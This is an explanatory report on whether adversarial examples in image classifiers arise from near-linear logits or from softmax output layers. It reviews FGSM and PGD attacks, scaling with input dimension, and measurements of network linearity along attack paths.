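# Are adversarial examples caused by the linearity of classifiers or by their nonlinear output layers?

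## What is the disagreement about?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered pictures so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, but AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of them "ostrich". *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that Biggio and colleagues independently demonstrated the same weakness, also in 2013.

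Researchers agree that adversarial examples exist but disagree about why. The linear explanation attributes them to the nearly linear way in which a network computes its class scores. Other researchers attribute them to the function that turns those scores into probabilities, or to training through that function. This report calls any such claim an output-layer explanation. Following one image through a classifier helps show which step each explanation refers to.

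### From pixels to loss

Take a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. It has 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, so the input $x$ is a list of 784 numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the list it receives by weights, adds constants, and applies some simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Networks built for images usually begin with convolution layers, which pick out local features, and pooling layers, which shrink the picture, as Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, explain. The last hidden layer delivers a list of features $h(x)$, and a final linear step computes one raw score per class:

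$$z = W h(x) + b.$$

These scores are the logits. Ten digits give ten logits, and a logit can be −3 or 40; it is not yet a probability.

The output function makes it one. For a yes-or-no question the sigmoid is enough,

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. For several classes the standard choice is the softmax,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}},$$

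which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier chooses the first class, and its confidence (the probability it reports for the class it chooses) is 0.936. With two classes the softmax is just a sigmoid of the difference between the logits.

Training adjusts the weights over many images to reduce a number called the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. In the example above, the loss is 0.066 if the first class is correct and 3.066 if the second is.

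An attacker computes gradients in the same way, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, which moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$, the perturbation size. An iterative attack takes many smaller steps and moves the image back within $\epsilon$ of the original whenever a step exceeds that limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard version. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents FGSM and PGD as one-step and multi-step attempts at the same maximisation. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its type.

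The logit gap is the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. In the example, it is 3. When it drops below zero, the classifier misclassifies the input.

### Too nonlinear, then too linear

Szegedy and colleagues used a numerical optimiser to find the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen wrong label. On MNIST, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (a root-mean-square average) reduced the attacked model's accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, yet the model still labelled about half of them correctly. A deliberate search therefore finds errors that random sampling misses, which led the group to picture adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the space of inputs. They compare these pockets to the rational numbers, which make up a vanishing share of the number line but lie arbitrarily close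 to every point on it.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) turn the analogy into a classifier in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. It classifies numbers as positive or negative, and gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is practically never rational, so the classifier's test score is perfect. But every test point has rational neighbours as close as you like, and all of them are adversarial examples.

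That rule is possible but very odd, and the analogy doesn't explain why a trained network would end up with anything like it. The usual answer is strong nonlinearity. Tanay and Griffin attribute that answer to Szegedy and colleagues, as do Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, but both do so more firmly than the 2013 text warrants. Szegedy and colleagues call the learned mappings "fairly discontinuous" and describe the output unit as a highly nonlinear function of its input, but they never state that nonlinearity creates the pockets. Their remark about the output unit concerns the whole stack of layers between the image and the output, not the softmax at the end, so it isn't an early output-layer explanation either.

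The 2013 results also gave reason to doubt that depth and nonlinearity were to blame. Three of the MNIST models had no hidden layers, only a linear map and a softmax, and the attack worked on them too. Fooling the most lightly regularised of the three took an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, argued the opposite, that models are "too linear, rather than too nonlinear". In a linear model with many inputs, many tiny input changes can each push the score the same way and together change it a lot. On this account, deep networks have the same problem because their designers choose components that behave almost linearly, which are easier to train. Networks with sigmoid hidden units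 also fit this account, because people tune them to stay on the steep, nearly straight part of the sigmoid curve.

The main evidence was how well a crude attack works. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, one FGSM step gave a linear softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%, and gave a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) an error rate of 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that an example made against one model often fools another, which is hard to explain if wrong answers occur only in tiny, scattered pockets. Both observations are evidence against pockets, but weaker evidence for linearity. A successful single step shows that the gradient at the starting point gives a damaging direction, but the logits may still curve considerably along the way. The change is also visible, since 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range. Goodfellow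 and colleagues defend its size on the ground that MNIST images are essentially black and white and people can still read the altered digits.

Around 2019, researchers began to look for the cause at the output end of the network, and different groups blamed different parts of it. That year, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, Verma and Swami blamed the combination of the softmax and the usual "one-hot" encoding, in which the target for each class has a 1 in that class's position and 0 elsewhere. They argued that the softmax gives two classes similar probabilities only when their logits are nearly equal, which is a small fraction of the possible combinations, and is close to certain almost everywhere else. They proposed giving each class a codeword that differs from the others in many positions, so that an attacker has to disturb several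 outputs at once.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, object to using the softmax during training. The loss then depends only on the logits' relative values, so it doesn't push the features of a class to cluster, and they spread out thinly. Nar and colleagues argue that the cross-entropy loss can leave the decision boundary much too close to the training points when the features occupy only a few dimensions. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, point to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. If a classifier with no "don't know" option rules out one class, it must assign the probability to another. None of these authors claims that the output function alone is responsible. Nar and colleagues name low-rank features alongside the loss in their title, and Li and colleagues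 list linearity as a separate cause.

The dispute remains unresolved. In 2021, *The Dimpled Manifold Model* listed both "too nonlinear" and "too linear" among the proposed explanations. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) see "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism" and propose superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. A follow-up, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), still treats the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

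Some of the conflict is only apparent, because the two explanations concern different parts of the classifier. The linear explanation concerns the mapping from pixels to logits. An output-layer explanation concerns the mapping from logits to probabilities, or how that mapping affects the weights during training. A classifier can have nearly linear logits and a very nonlinear softmax, and most are roughly like this, so showing that one explanation is right does not refute the other. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because different authors use "vulnerable" and "linear" to mean different things.

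### What counts as vulnerable

The simplest meaning is that a small change flips the predicted label, i.e. that the logit gap goes negative. Suppose an attack moves the logits in the earlier example from 4, 1 and 0 to 2, 2.5 and 0. The second class now wins, with a confidence of 0.59. Multiplying all three new logits by ten leaves their order unchanged but raises that confidence to 0.99. The label depends only on which logit is largest, whereas the confidence depends on how far apart the logits are and on how the output function converts those distances into probabilities.

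Many authors care mostly about how confident a classifier is in its wrong answers. Verma and Swami call this overconfidence the central challenge of adversarial examples. Li and colleagues call a classifier "unreliable" if it is wrong with low confidence and "misleading", which they consider worse, if it is wrong with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues also rely on confidence when they argue that RBF networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, are "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. The RBF network they tested got 55.4% of its FGSM examples wrong, with an average confidence of 1.2% on the mistakes. It counts as immune only if an adversarial example has to cause a confident mistake.

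Confidence is also an imprecise way to compare attacks. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading for Evaluating the Strength* (2018) points out that a computer with limited decimal precision rounds a very high probability to exactly 1, where it stays even as the logit keeps growing. Two adversarial examples can therefore both show 100% confidence when one lies much further past the boundary than the other.

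"Vulnerable" can also mean, though this is usually left unstated, that an attacker can easily find an adversarial example by following the gradient. Vulnerability in this sense depends on the attacker's search as well as the model. *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020) observes that attacks which work on softmax probabilities tend to run into vanishing gradients. Without a gradient to follow, a search can fail even when an adversarial example is very close, a problem known as gradient masking. For example, Verma and Swami's codeword-based model did very well against standard attacks, including PGD. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) recounts that other researchers then ran PGD with a loss function designed for that defence and significantly reduced the model's robustness. At least some of the original score seems to have reflected how hard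 adversarial examples were to find rather than how few there were.

### What counts as linear

In the strictest sense, a function is linear if it has the form $w^\top x + b$, with the same $w$ and $b$ over the whole input space. (Mathematicians call this "affine" because of the constant, but papers on adversarial examples usually call it linear.) The logit of logistic regression is linear in this sense, and for such a model FGSM gives exactly the most damaging perturbation of its size. No one claims that a deep network is linear in this way.

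A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and the logits are a different linear function of the input in each one. Every ReLU network has this property by construction, however nonlinear its logits are overall, so the property can hardly explain why some networks are more vulnerable to adversarial examples than others.

What the linear explanation needs for a deep network is a claim about distance: that over the whole size of the attack the logits stay close to their tangent plane,

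$$z(x+\eta) \approx z(x) + \nabla z(x)^\top \eta \quad \text{whenever no pixel moves by more than } \epsilon.$$

This is local linearity, and it cannot be inferred from the number of linear pieces. A function with a hundred kinks is almost a straight line if its slope only alternates between 1.00 and 1.01. But if a function has a single kink, and is flat on one side and steep on the other, the tangent at an input just beside the kink can completely fail to approximate the function past it.

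The distinction matters for interpreting *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper presents this as falsifying the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result does falsify a version in which the whole attack stays inside one region. But Goodfellow and colleagues had already published a plot of logits along an attack in which the curves have kinks, and had called them "conspicuously piecewise linear". Counting regions is weaker evidence against the tangent-plane version than measuring how much the slope changes from one region to the next.

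Linearity is also distinct from slope. A function can be perfectly linear yet barely respond to its input, so that small perturbations hardly change its output. Li and colleagues set out to "weaken the linearity" of a four-layer ReLU network on MNIST with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Smaller weights tend to make the logits less steep, but the network is still built from linear pieces. Under FGSM, the accuracy curves for different amounts of weight decay crossed repeatedly as the attack grew, and they accept that these curves alone cannot show that linearity caused the lost accuracy. The confidence curves separated cleanly. The experiment was therefore presented as a test of whether linearity makes classifiers vulnerable, but it showed the narrower result that a penalty on large weights changes how confident a network is under attack.

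## How can a small change fool a linear model?

The linear explanation starts from logistic regression, about the simplest classifier there is. It computes one logit, $z = w^\top x + b$, and answers "yes" when that logit is positive. Suppose an attacker may change each of the $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$. A perturbation $\eta$ then changes the logit by

$$w^\top \eta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \eta_i.$$

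Each term involves a single pixel, so the attacker can choose every pixel separately. To push the logit up, they raise the pixels with positive weights by $\epsilon$ and lower the pixels with negative weights by $\epsilon$, i.e. they use $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every term becomes $\epsilon |w_i|$ and nothing cancels. If $m$ is the average absolute weight, the total shift is

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n.$$

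So a tiny $\epsilon$ can produce a large shift if there are enough inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography". The model responds to a faint signal that happens to line up with its weights, even if the image contains much stronger signals. They also argued that a classifier should ignore such a signal because digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range.

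Suppose an image has 784 pixels, every weight is +0.05 or −0.05, and $\epsilon = 0.25$. The shift in the logit is then $0.25 \times 0.05 \times 784 = 9.8$. An image with a logit of 5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.993, drops to a logit of −4.8 and a probability of 0.008. If each pixel instead moves by 0.25 up or down at random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is only $0.25 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.35$. Random noise would have to produce a shift about fourteen times its typical size to change the answer, which practically never happens. Szegedy and colleagues had observed the same contrast between noise and a deliberate search.

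The smallest $\epsilon$ that brings the logit to zero in this example is $|z| / \sum |w_i|$, here 5/39.2, or about 0.13. That is an eighth of the brightness range and easy to see. A change of 1/255 per pixel would shift the logit by only 0.15. To get an invisible attack from the same formula, we need more inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, and with weights of 0.05 a change of 1/255 would shift the logit by almost 30. But we have no reason yet to assume that the weights would stay at 0.05 when the number of inputs grows almost two-hundredfold, and we don't know the logit of the unchanged photograph. Most of the later argument about the linear explanation concerns these two issues.

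### Why one gradient step is enough

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the perturbation above exactly. Write the true label as $y = 1$ or $y = -1$. The cross-entropy loss is $L = \log(1 + e^{-yz})$, and its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = -y\,\sigma(-yz)\,w.$$

The factor $\sigma(-yz)$ is positive, so it scales the gradient without changing the sign of any component. FGSM therefore adds $-\epsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which lowers $yz$ by $\epsilon \sum |w_i|$. No perturbation within the limit can lower $yz$ further, and the loss rises whenever $yz$ falls, so no other attack within the limit, including an iterative one, can raise the loss more. The perturbation is the same for every image of a class because $w$ doesn't depend on $x$.

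With three or more classes this is no longer quite true. Let $w_k$ be the weights for class $k$. The gradient is $\sum_k p_k (w_k - w_y)$, which weights each rival class by its probability. A step along its sign can be a compromise between rivals when a step toward one of them would work better. Dou, Osher and Wang (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks*, prove that for a linear layer followed by a softmax, an FGSM step of any size never lowers the loss. The loss is a convex function of the image, so it never falls below its tangent plane, and the tangent plane rises in the direction of the step. A different step of the same size may still raise the loss more.

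An exact answer is still easy to compute for a linear model. Ignoring the limits of the brightness range, class $k$ can overtake the true class $y$ precisely when

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_{k,i} - w_{y,i}| > z_y - z_k.$$

For ten digits, nine such comparisons determine whether an image has an adversarial example within $\epsilon$. The left side depends only on the weights and the right side is the difference between two logits, so neither side uses the probabilities.

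### What the 2014 experiments found

Goodfellow and colleagues first trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST. It made 1.6% errors on ordinary test digits and 99% errors after an FGSM step with $\epsilon = 0.25$. Since FGSM is exact here, that 99% is not an artefact of a lucky or unlucky attack. They then attacked a range of other models:

| Model | Data | $\epsilon$ | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the errors |
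|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.1, on rescaled pixels | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Maxout network after adversarial training | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |

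The linear softmax classifier was wrong more often than the deep maxout network, but its wrong predictions had lower confidence. Depth seems to be associated with more confident mistakes, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate a cause.

Two control experiments fit the arithmetic of the worked example. Training a maxout network on digits with random noise of $\pm 0.25$ per pixel left its error rate under FGSM at 86.2%, and noise drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25 left it at 90.4%. The proposed explanation is that such noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed set of weights, so training on it rarely exposes the network to the direction in which it is weak. Averaging the predictions of twelve networks with different random starting points didn't help much either. Even when the attack targeted only one of the twelve, the average was wrong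 87.9% of the time, which would be surprising if each network had its own flaws.

Adversarial training did help, and it can do so because of a difference between deep and linear models. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot be flat around each training image and still give different images different labels. A network with a hidden layer can, if training finds the right weights, so Goodfellow and colleagues thought it "somewhat misguided" to single out deep networks for criticism. However, the 17.9% figure covers only the one-step attack. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) recount in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that stronger attacks, which take several steps, soon defeated this kind of training.

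The RBF network was meant to show how a nonlinear model behaves. In its simplest form, an RBF unit gives its class a probability of $\exp(-\beta \lVert x - \mu \rVert^2)$, where $\mu$ is a stored point and $\beta$ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. An FGSM step with $\epsilon = 0.25$ can move a 784-pixel image up to $0.25 \times 28 = 7$ units. Because the probability falls exponentially with the squared distance from $\mu$, a step this large can reduce it sharply. A linear logit, by contrast, keeps growing as the image moves further in the right direction. The RBF network's average confidence on clean digits was 60.6%, and the attack removed nearly all of it.

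The output layer complicates using this result as evidence for linearity. A softmax over ten classes must give its top class at least 10%, so an average confidence of 1.2% is possible only because the RBF network's outputs do not have to add up to 1. The experiment therefore changes two things at once: the shape of the scores and whether the network has a "none of these" option. Li and colleagues' argument about probabilities that must sum to 1 would predict some of the same drop. The group also tried deeper networks with quadratic units, but these did not provide a better test, because every one that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its own training set.

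### Do different models make the same mistake?

When an adversarial example made for one network also fools another, the two networks often assign it the same wrong class. The linear explanation can account for this if every network trained on MNIST resembles the linear classifier one would get from the same data. The networks would then have similar weights, so the same perturbation would push them all towards the same wrong digit.

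To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and passed them to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. On the examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Those figures mostly reflect how often each shallow model was wrong. On examples that both the maxout network and the shallow model misclassified, the two chose the same class 84.6% of the time for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the RBF network.

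The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% is in the predicted direction, but 54.3% is high for the RBF network, which is supposed to be the nonlinear one. With nine wrong digits to choose from, two models that picked evenly and independently would agree only about 11% of the time. The group concluded that the RBF network has "a strong linear component" to its behaviour, since it also matched the softmax classifier's wrong answers 53.6% of the time. That may be right, but the models could also agree because some digits look alike. A 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, and any reasonable classifier, linear or not, will tend to confuse similar-looking digits. Separating these explanations would take a baseline, such as how often the three models agree on their ordinary mistakes, and the experiment has none. The group claims only that a significant proportion of the shared errors is consistent with linear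 behaviour, which is about as much as the data support.

### Tanay and Griffin's objections

Tanay and Griffin dispute the argument even for linear models, starting with its formula. The shift $\epsilon m n$ grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score $w^\top x$ that it has to overcome, provided the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. The effect of the shift depends on its ratio to the score, which need not grow.

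They checked this on the 3s and 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by linear interpolation, then added a little noise (up to 0.05 either way) to every pixel of both the original and enlarged sets. On each set they trained a linear support vector machine, which looks for a flat boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible between the classes. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%. They then moved the test digits along the weight vector until 99% of them were misclassified. This took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels (28 and 200) gives a typical change per pixel of 0.16 in both cases, so the attack was as visible on the large digits as on the small ones, even though the large ones have 51 times as many pixels.

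Their next objection is that a linear classifier can have no adversarial examples at all. In their example, the images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learns weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right, and classifies new images perfectly. To bring a "black" image to the boundary, an attacker has to turn its whole right half mid-grey, at which point a person couldn't classify it either.

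If this classifier's weights on the right all equal $m$, the formula shows that an attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$ shifts the score by $0.25 \times 5{,}000 \times m = 1{,}250m$. That shift can be very large, but each image's score starts $0.5 \times 5{,}000 \times m = 2{,}500m$ from the boundary, so the attack covers only half the distance and the classification doesn't change.

Goodfellow and colleagues had written that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is *sufficient* to cause adversarial examples. The black-and-white problem refutes that. It leaves standing their more careful sentence, that a simple linear model "can have" adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, and a small change to the same toy problem illustrates it. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could be perfect. With a suitable penalty on the weights, the support vector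 machine still had only very weak adversarial examples. Without the penalty it fitted all the training images, noise included, and then a barely visible perturbation was enough to fool it. The number of inputs was the same and so was the linear form of the model. Only the weights had changed. (They go on to build a theory of their own about how a boundary ends up tilted so close to the data.)

Tanay and Griffin also doubt that the linear model's failures on MNIST are the same phenomenon as the failures of deep networks on photographs. The GoogLeNet example in the 2014 paper used $\epsilon = 0.007$, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and the perturbation looks like static. Fooling logistic regression on MNIST took changes that anyone can see. The 2014 paper describes the sign pattern of the model's weights as not readily recognisable as related to 3s and 7s, but Tanay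 and Griffin point out that the weights themselves look much like the average 3 with the average 7 subtracted. If so, the attack partly draws a 7 over the 3, which makes the classifier's change of answer less surprising. This seems right for the 3-versus-7 model, and it makes that model's 99% error rate weak evidence about what happens to GoogLeNet.

### Does the attack get stronger as images get larger?

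The objection about the score depends on how the score adds up. Leaving out the constant $b$, compare the shift with the score it has to cancel:

$$R = \frac{\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|}{\left| \sum_i w_i x_i \right|}.$$

The attack succeeds when $R$ is greater than 1 and the change to the input moves the model's score toward the other class. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change $R$, because the weights appear in both its numerator and its denominator.

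Suppose we enlarge an image by replacing every pixel with $k$ identical copies, and we copy the weights in the same way. Both sums grow by a factor of $k$, and $R$ does not change. Interpolation has nearly the same effect, which is why the large digits behaved like the small ones.

Suppose instead that the products $w_i x_i$ are as often positive as negative, with no pattern. The numerator of $R$ still grows in proportion to $n$, but the terms in the denominator mostly cancel, so it grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. If $s$ is the typical size of an input value, $R$ is about $(\epsilon/s)\sqrt{n}$. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $s = 0.5$, $R$ is about 14 for 784 inputs and 100 for 40,000. Under this assumption, more inputs do make the attack stronger, and Tanay and Griffin's objection fails.

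A trained classifier lies somewhere in between. It is accurate because the products tend to agree in sign for images of the right class. If this agreement contributes an average of $a$ per pixel, in the same units as $s$, the denominator behaves roughly like $m(an + s\sqrt{n})$. When $n$ is large, the $an$ term dominates and $R$ levels off near $\epsilon / a$. So $R$ keeps growing only if $a$ shrinks as pixels are added. Enlarging digits keeps $a$ constant by construction, so enlarged digits are a rather favourable case for the objection.

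Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive the square root differently in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They accept the 2014 approach of looking for the fault in the classifier, but correct its arithmetic. Before training, programmers give each unit in a network random weights whose typical size $m$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the unit. This keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. With weights of this size, the shift $\epsilon m n$ grows as $\sqrt{n}$, not as $n$. The score of a clean image stays about the same size, so the ratio of the shift to the score also grows as $\sqrt{n}$.

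They prove that, for a broad class of fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's components grows as $\sqrt{n}$. Multiplying that sum by $\epsilon$ gives the increase in loss predicted from the tangent plane. The proof assumes that weights have zero mean and the standard initial variance, that weights in different layers are independent, and that ReLUs block half of their inputs regardless of the weights. These assumptions are good approximations for a newly initialised network, but they don't hold after training, as the group says. The theorems also don't cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

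The evidence that the theorem's result extends to practical networks therefore comes from experiments. The group enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained convolutional networks of similar structure and equal parameter count on each size. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every size. The gradient sum still grew as $\sqrt{n}$ after ordinary training, and PGD attacks of less than a thousandth of the pixel range succeeded more often on the larger images. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the effect. Strong enough adversarial training removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the same point.

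Two experiments that enlarge images without adding information give opposite results, and a linear model trained by gradient descent suggests why. Each update to its weights is a multiple of a training image. If every image has identical values within a block of copied pixels, every update is also identical within the block, so training preserves any random initial differences between those weights. These differences don't affect the output on clean images, because they cancel when all the pixels in the block are equal. But an attacker can move the pixels in a block in opposite directions and exploit all the leftover differences, whose total contribution to the shift grows as $\sqrt{n}$. The enlarged digits showed no such growth because their classifier, a support vector machine with a penalty on its weights, has no random starting point.

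Neither group tested this account, and it is exact only for the linear case. But it fits reports by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that gradients away from the training images seem to drift back towards their behaviour at initialisation, and that PGD training acts on enlarged images as if it had first shrunk them to their original size. If the account is right, the two results don't conflict. The enlarged digits show that extra pixels don't make a model easier to fool when its weights are as smooth as the data, and the enlarged CIFAR-10 images show that ordinary training of a network doesn't produce such weights.

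Images with copied pixels are artificial, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found essentially the same dependence on size when they shrank real photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, drawn from twelve ImageNet classes. With PGD training, though, networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full-sized photographs than on the shrunken ones. The extra detail in real photographs evidently helps a network, provided training also restrains the gradients.

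### Is it the classifier or the data?

The growth with image size might have nothing to do with linearity. Shafahi and colleagues prove a result that holds for *any* classifier, however nonlinear. Suppose images of a class are spread over the cube of all possible pixel values, and $U$ is the highest density the class reaches anywhere. If the classifier assigns that class no more than half of the cube, a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

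$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi \epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

In high dimensions, if a region fills less than half the cube, almost all of its points lie close to its edge. The Euclidean length of a fixed change to every pixel also grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so for a given visibility the exponential term quickly becomes negligible as images get larger.

The strength of the bound then depends on $U$. If a class occupies a tiny part of the cube, $U$ is enormous and the bound can drop below zero, where it guarantees nothing. The bound is also weak for the per-pixel limit that FGSM uses. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data, not dimension as such. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue instead that if higher resolution makes networks more fragile, something is wrong with the networks. Neighbouring pixels in real images become more alike as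 resolution increases, so real classes are far from evenly spread, and the extra detail should make classification easier.

The newest evidence supports part of each position. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which varied $n$ while keeping the content the same, and attacked several kinds of neural network, including some designed for robustness. The larger the images, the smaller the distortion needed to reach a given success rate. But the share of the cube that each class occupies also shrank exponentially with the number of pixels, and the general theorem is weak under that condition, so the geometry of the cube alone can't easily explain the trend. The results don't establish that the networks are at fault either,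 and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the interplay of geometry and data or from the architecture of the networks.

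## Do deep networks behave linearly over the distance of an attack?

A deep network's gradient corresponds to the fixed weights of a linear model, except that it can change as the attack moves the image. FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the original image. The linear explanation therefore applies to deep networks only to the extent that this gradient still describes the network's behavior at the end of the step.

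For any network, the change in a logit along a perturbation $\eta$ depends on the slopes it meets on the way:

$$z(x+\eta) - z(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla z(x+t\eta)^\top \eta \; dt.$$

If the gradient stays constant, the right side is $\nabla z(x)^\top \eta$, the tangent-plane prediction. In a ReLU network, the gradient stays constant only for short stretches. As long as no unit switches between passing its input on and outputting zero, the network is equivalent to multiplying the image by a fixed matrix and adding a constant. When a unit switches, its contribution to the gradient appears or vanishes, and the slope of the logits changes. The logits are therefore piecewise linear along the path from an image to its adversarial version.

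### Logits along one line

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a single image, a handwritten 4. They moved it forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network against $\epsilon$. The curves are straight for long stretches, with visible bends between them. The network classifies the image correctly only in a narrow band around $\epsilon = 0$. Outside that band, its wrong answers are stable over a wide range of $\epsilon$.

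The plot is good evidence against the "pockets" picture, in which wrong answers would appear and disappear along the line. It is weaker evidence for local linearity, because it covers only one image and one direction, and it extends to values of $\epsilon$ so large that the input no longer looks like a digit. A piecewise linear network has a finite number of bends along any line, so its logits are exactly linear beyond the last bend, however much they bend near the image. Any such network therefore looks fairly linear on a wide enough plot. The attack in the 2014 experiments covered only the range from $\epsilon = 0$ to $0.25$.

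### Finding every bend

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced the plot with an exact computation called ExactLine. It takes two inputs, $Q$ and $R$, and finds every point on the straight line between them where the network's function bends.

In a layer of ReLU units, the input to unit $i$ changes at a constant rate along the line, from $Q_i$ to $R_i$, so it can cross zero at most once, a fraction $-Q_i/(R_i - Q_i)$ of the way along. ExactLine computes this fraction for every unit, keeps the fractions between 0 and 1, and sorts them to get the positions of the bends that the layer adds. It then repeats the procedure on each piece between bends for the next layer.

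Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a toy network that scores loan applicants by age and income. One applicant moves from age 20 and $30,000 a year to age 30 and $50,000. The input to the first unit rises from −1 to 2, so the unit switches on a third of the way along. The input to the second falls from 4 to −2, so that unit switches off two thirds of the way along. The network's output therefore has three linear pieces, which meet at ages of about 23 years 4 months and 26 years 8 months.

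In the worst case, the number of linear pieces along a line grows exponentially with the number of layers. In practice, most units never switch along a given line, and computing the pieces often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

They then counted pieces per unit of distance from a test image to its FGSM version, and did the same for a random perturbation of equal size. They included networks trained to be robust with either PGD or DiffAI, which trains on computed bounds for the network's worst output instead of on attacked images. The table gives median ratios.

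| Training | Data | Pieces on the FGSM path ÷ pieces on a random path | Pieces in the ordinary network ÷ pieces in this one (FGSM path) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MNIST | 1.36 | – |
| PGD | MNIST | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| DiffAI | MNIST | 0.98 | 3.05 |
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 1.78 | – |
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 1.84 | 1.48 |
| DiffAI | CIFAR-10 | 1.67 | 3.37 |

For an ordinary MNIST network, the FGSM path typically has 36% more pieces than a random one, though it has slightly fewer for about a quarter of the images. On CIFAR-10 the difference is larger and more consistent.

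Many pieces with nearly the same slope would still be consistent with the linear explanation, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each later piece, weighting the pieces by length. The average difference was more than 250%, and they concluded that the tangent plane approximates the network poorly over the length of an attack.

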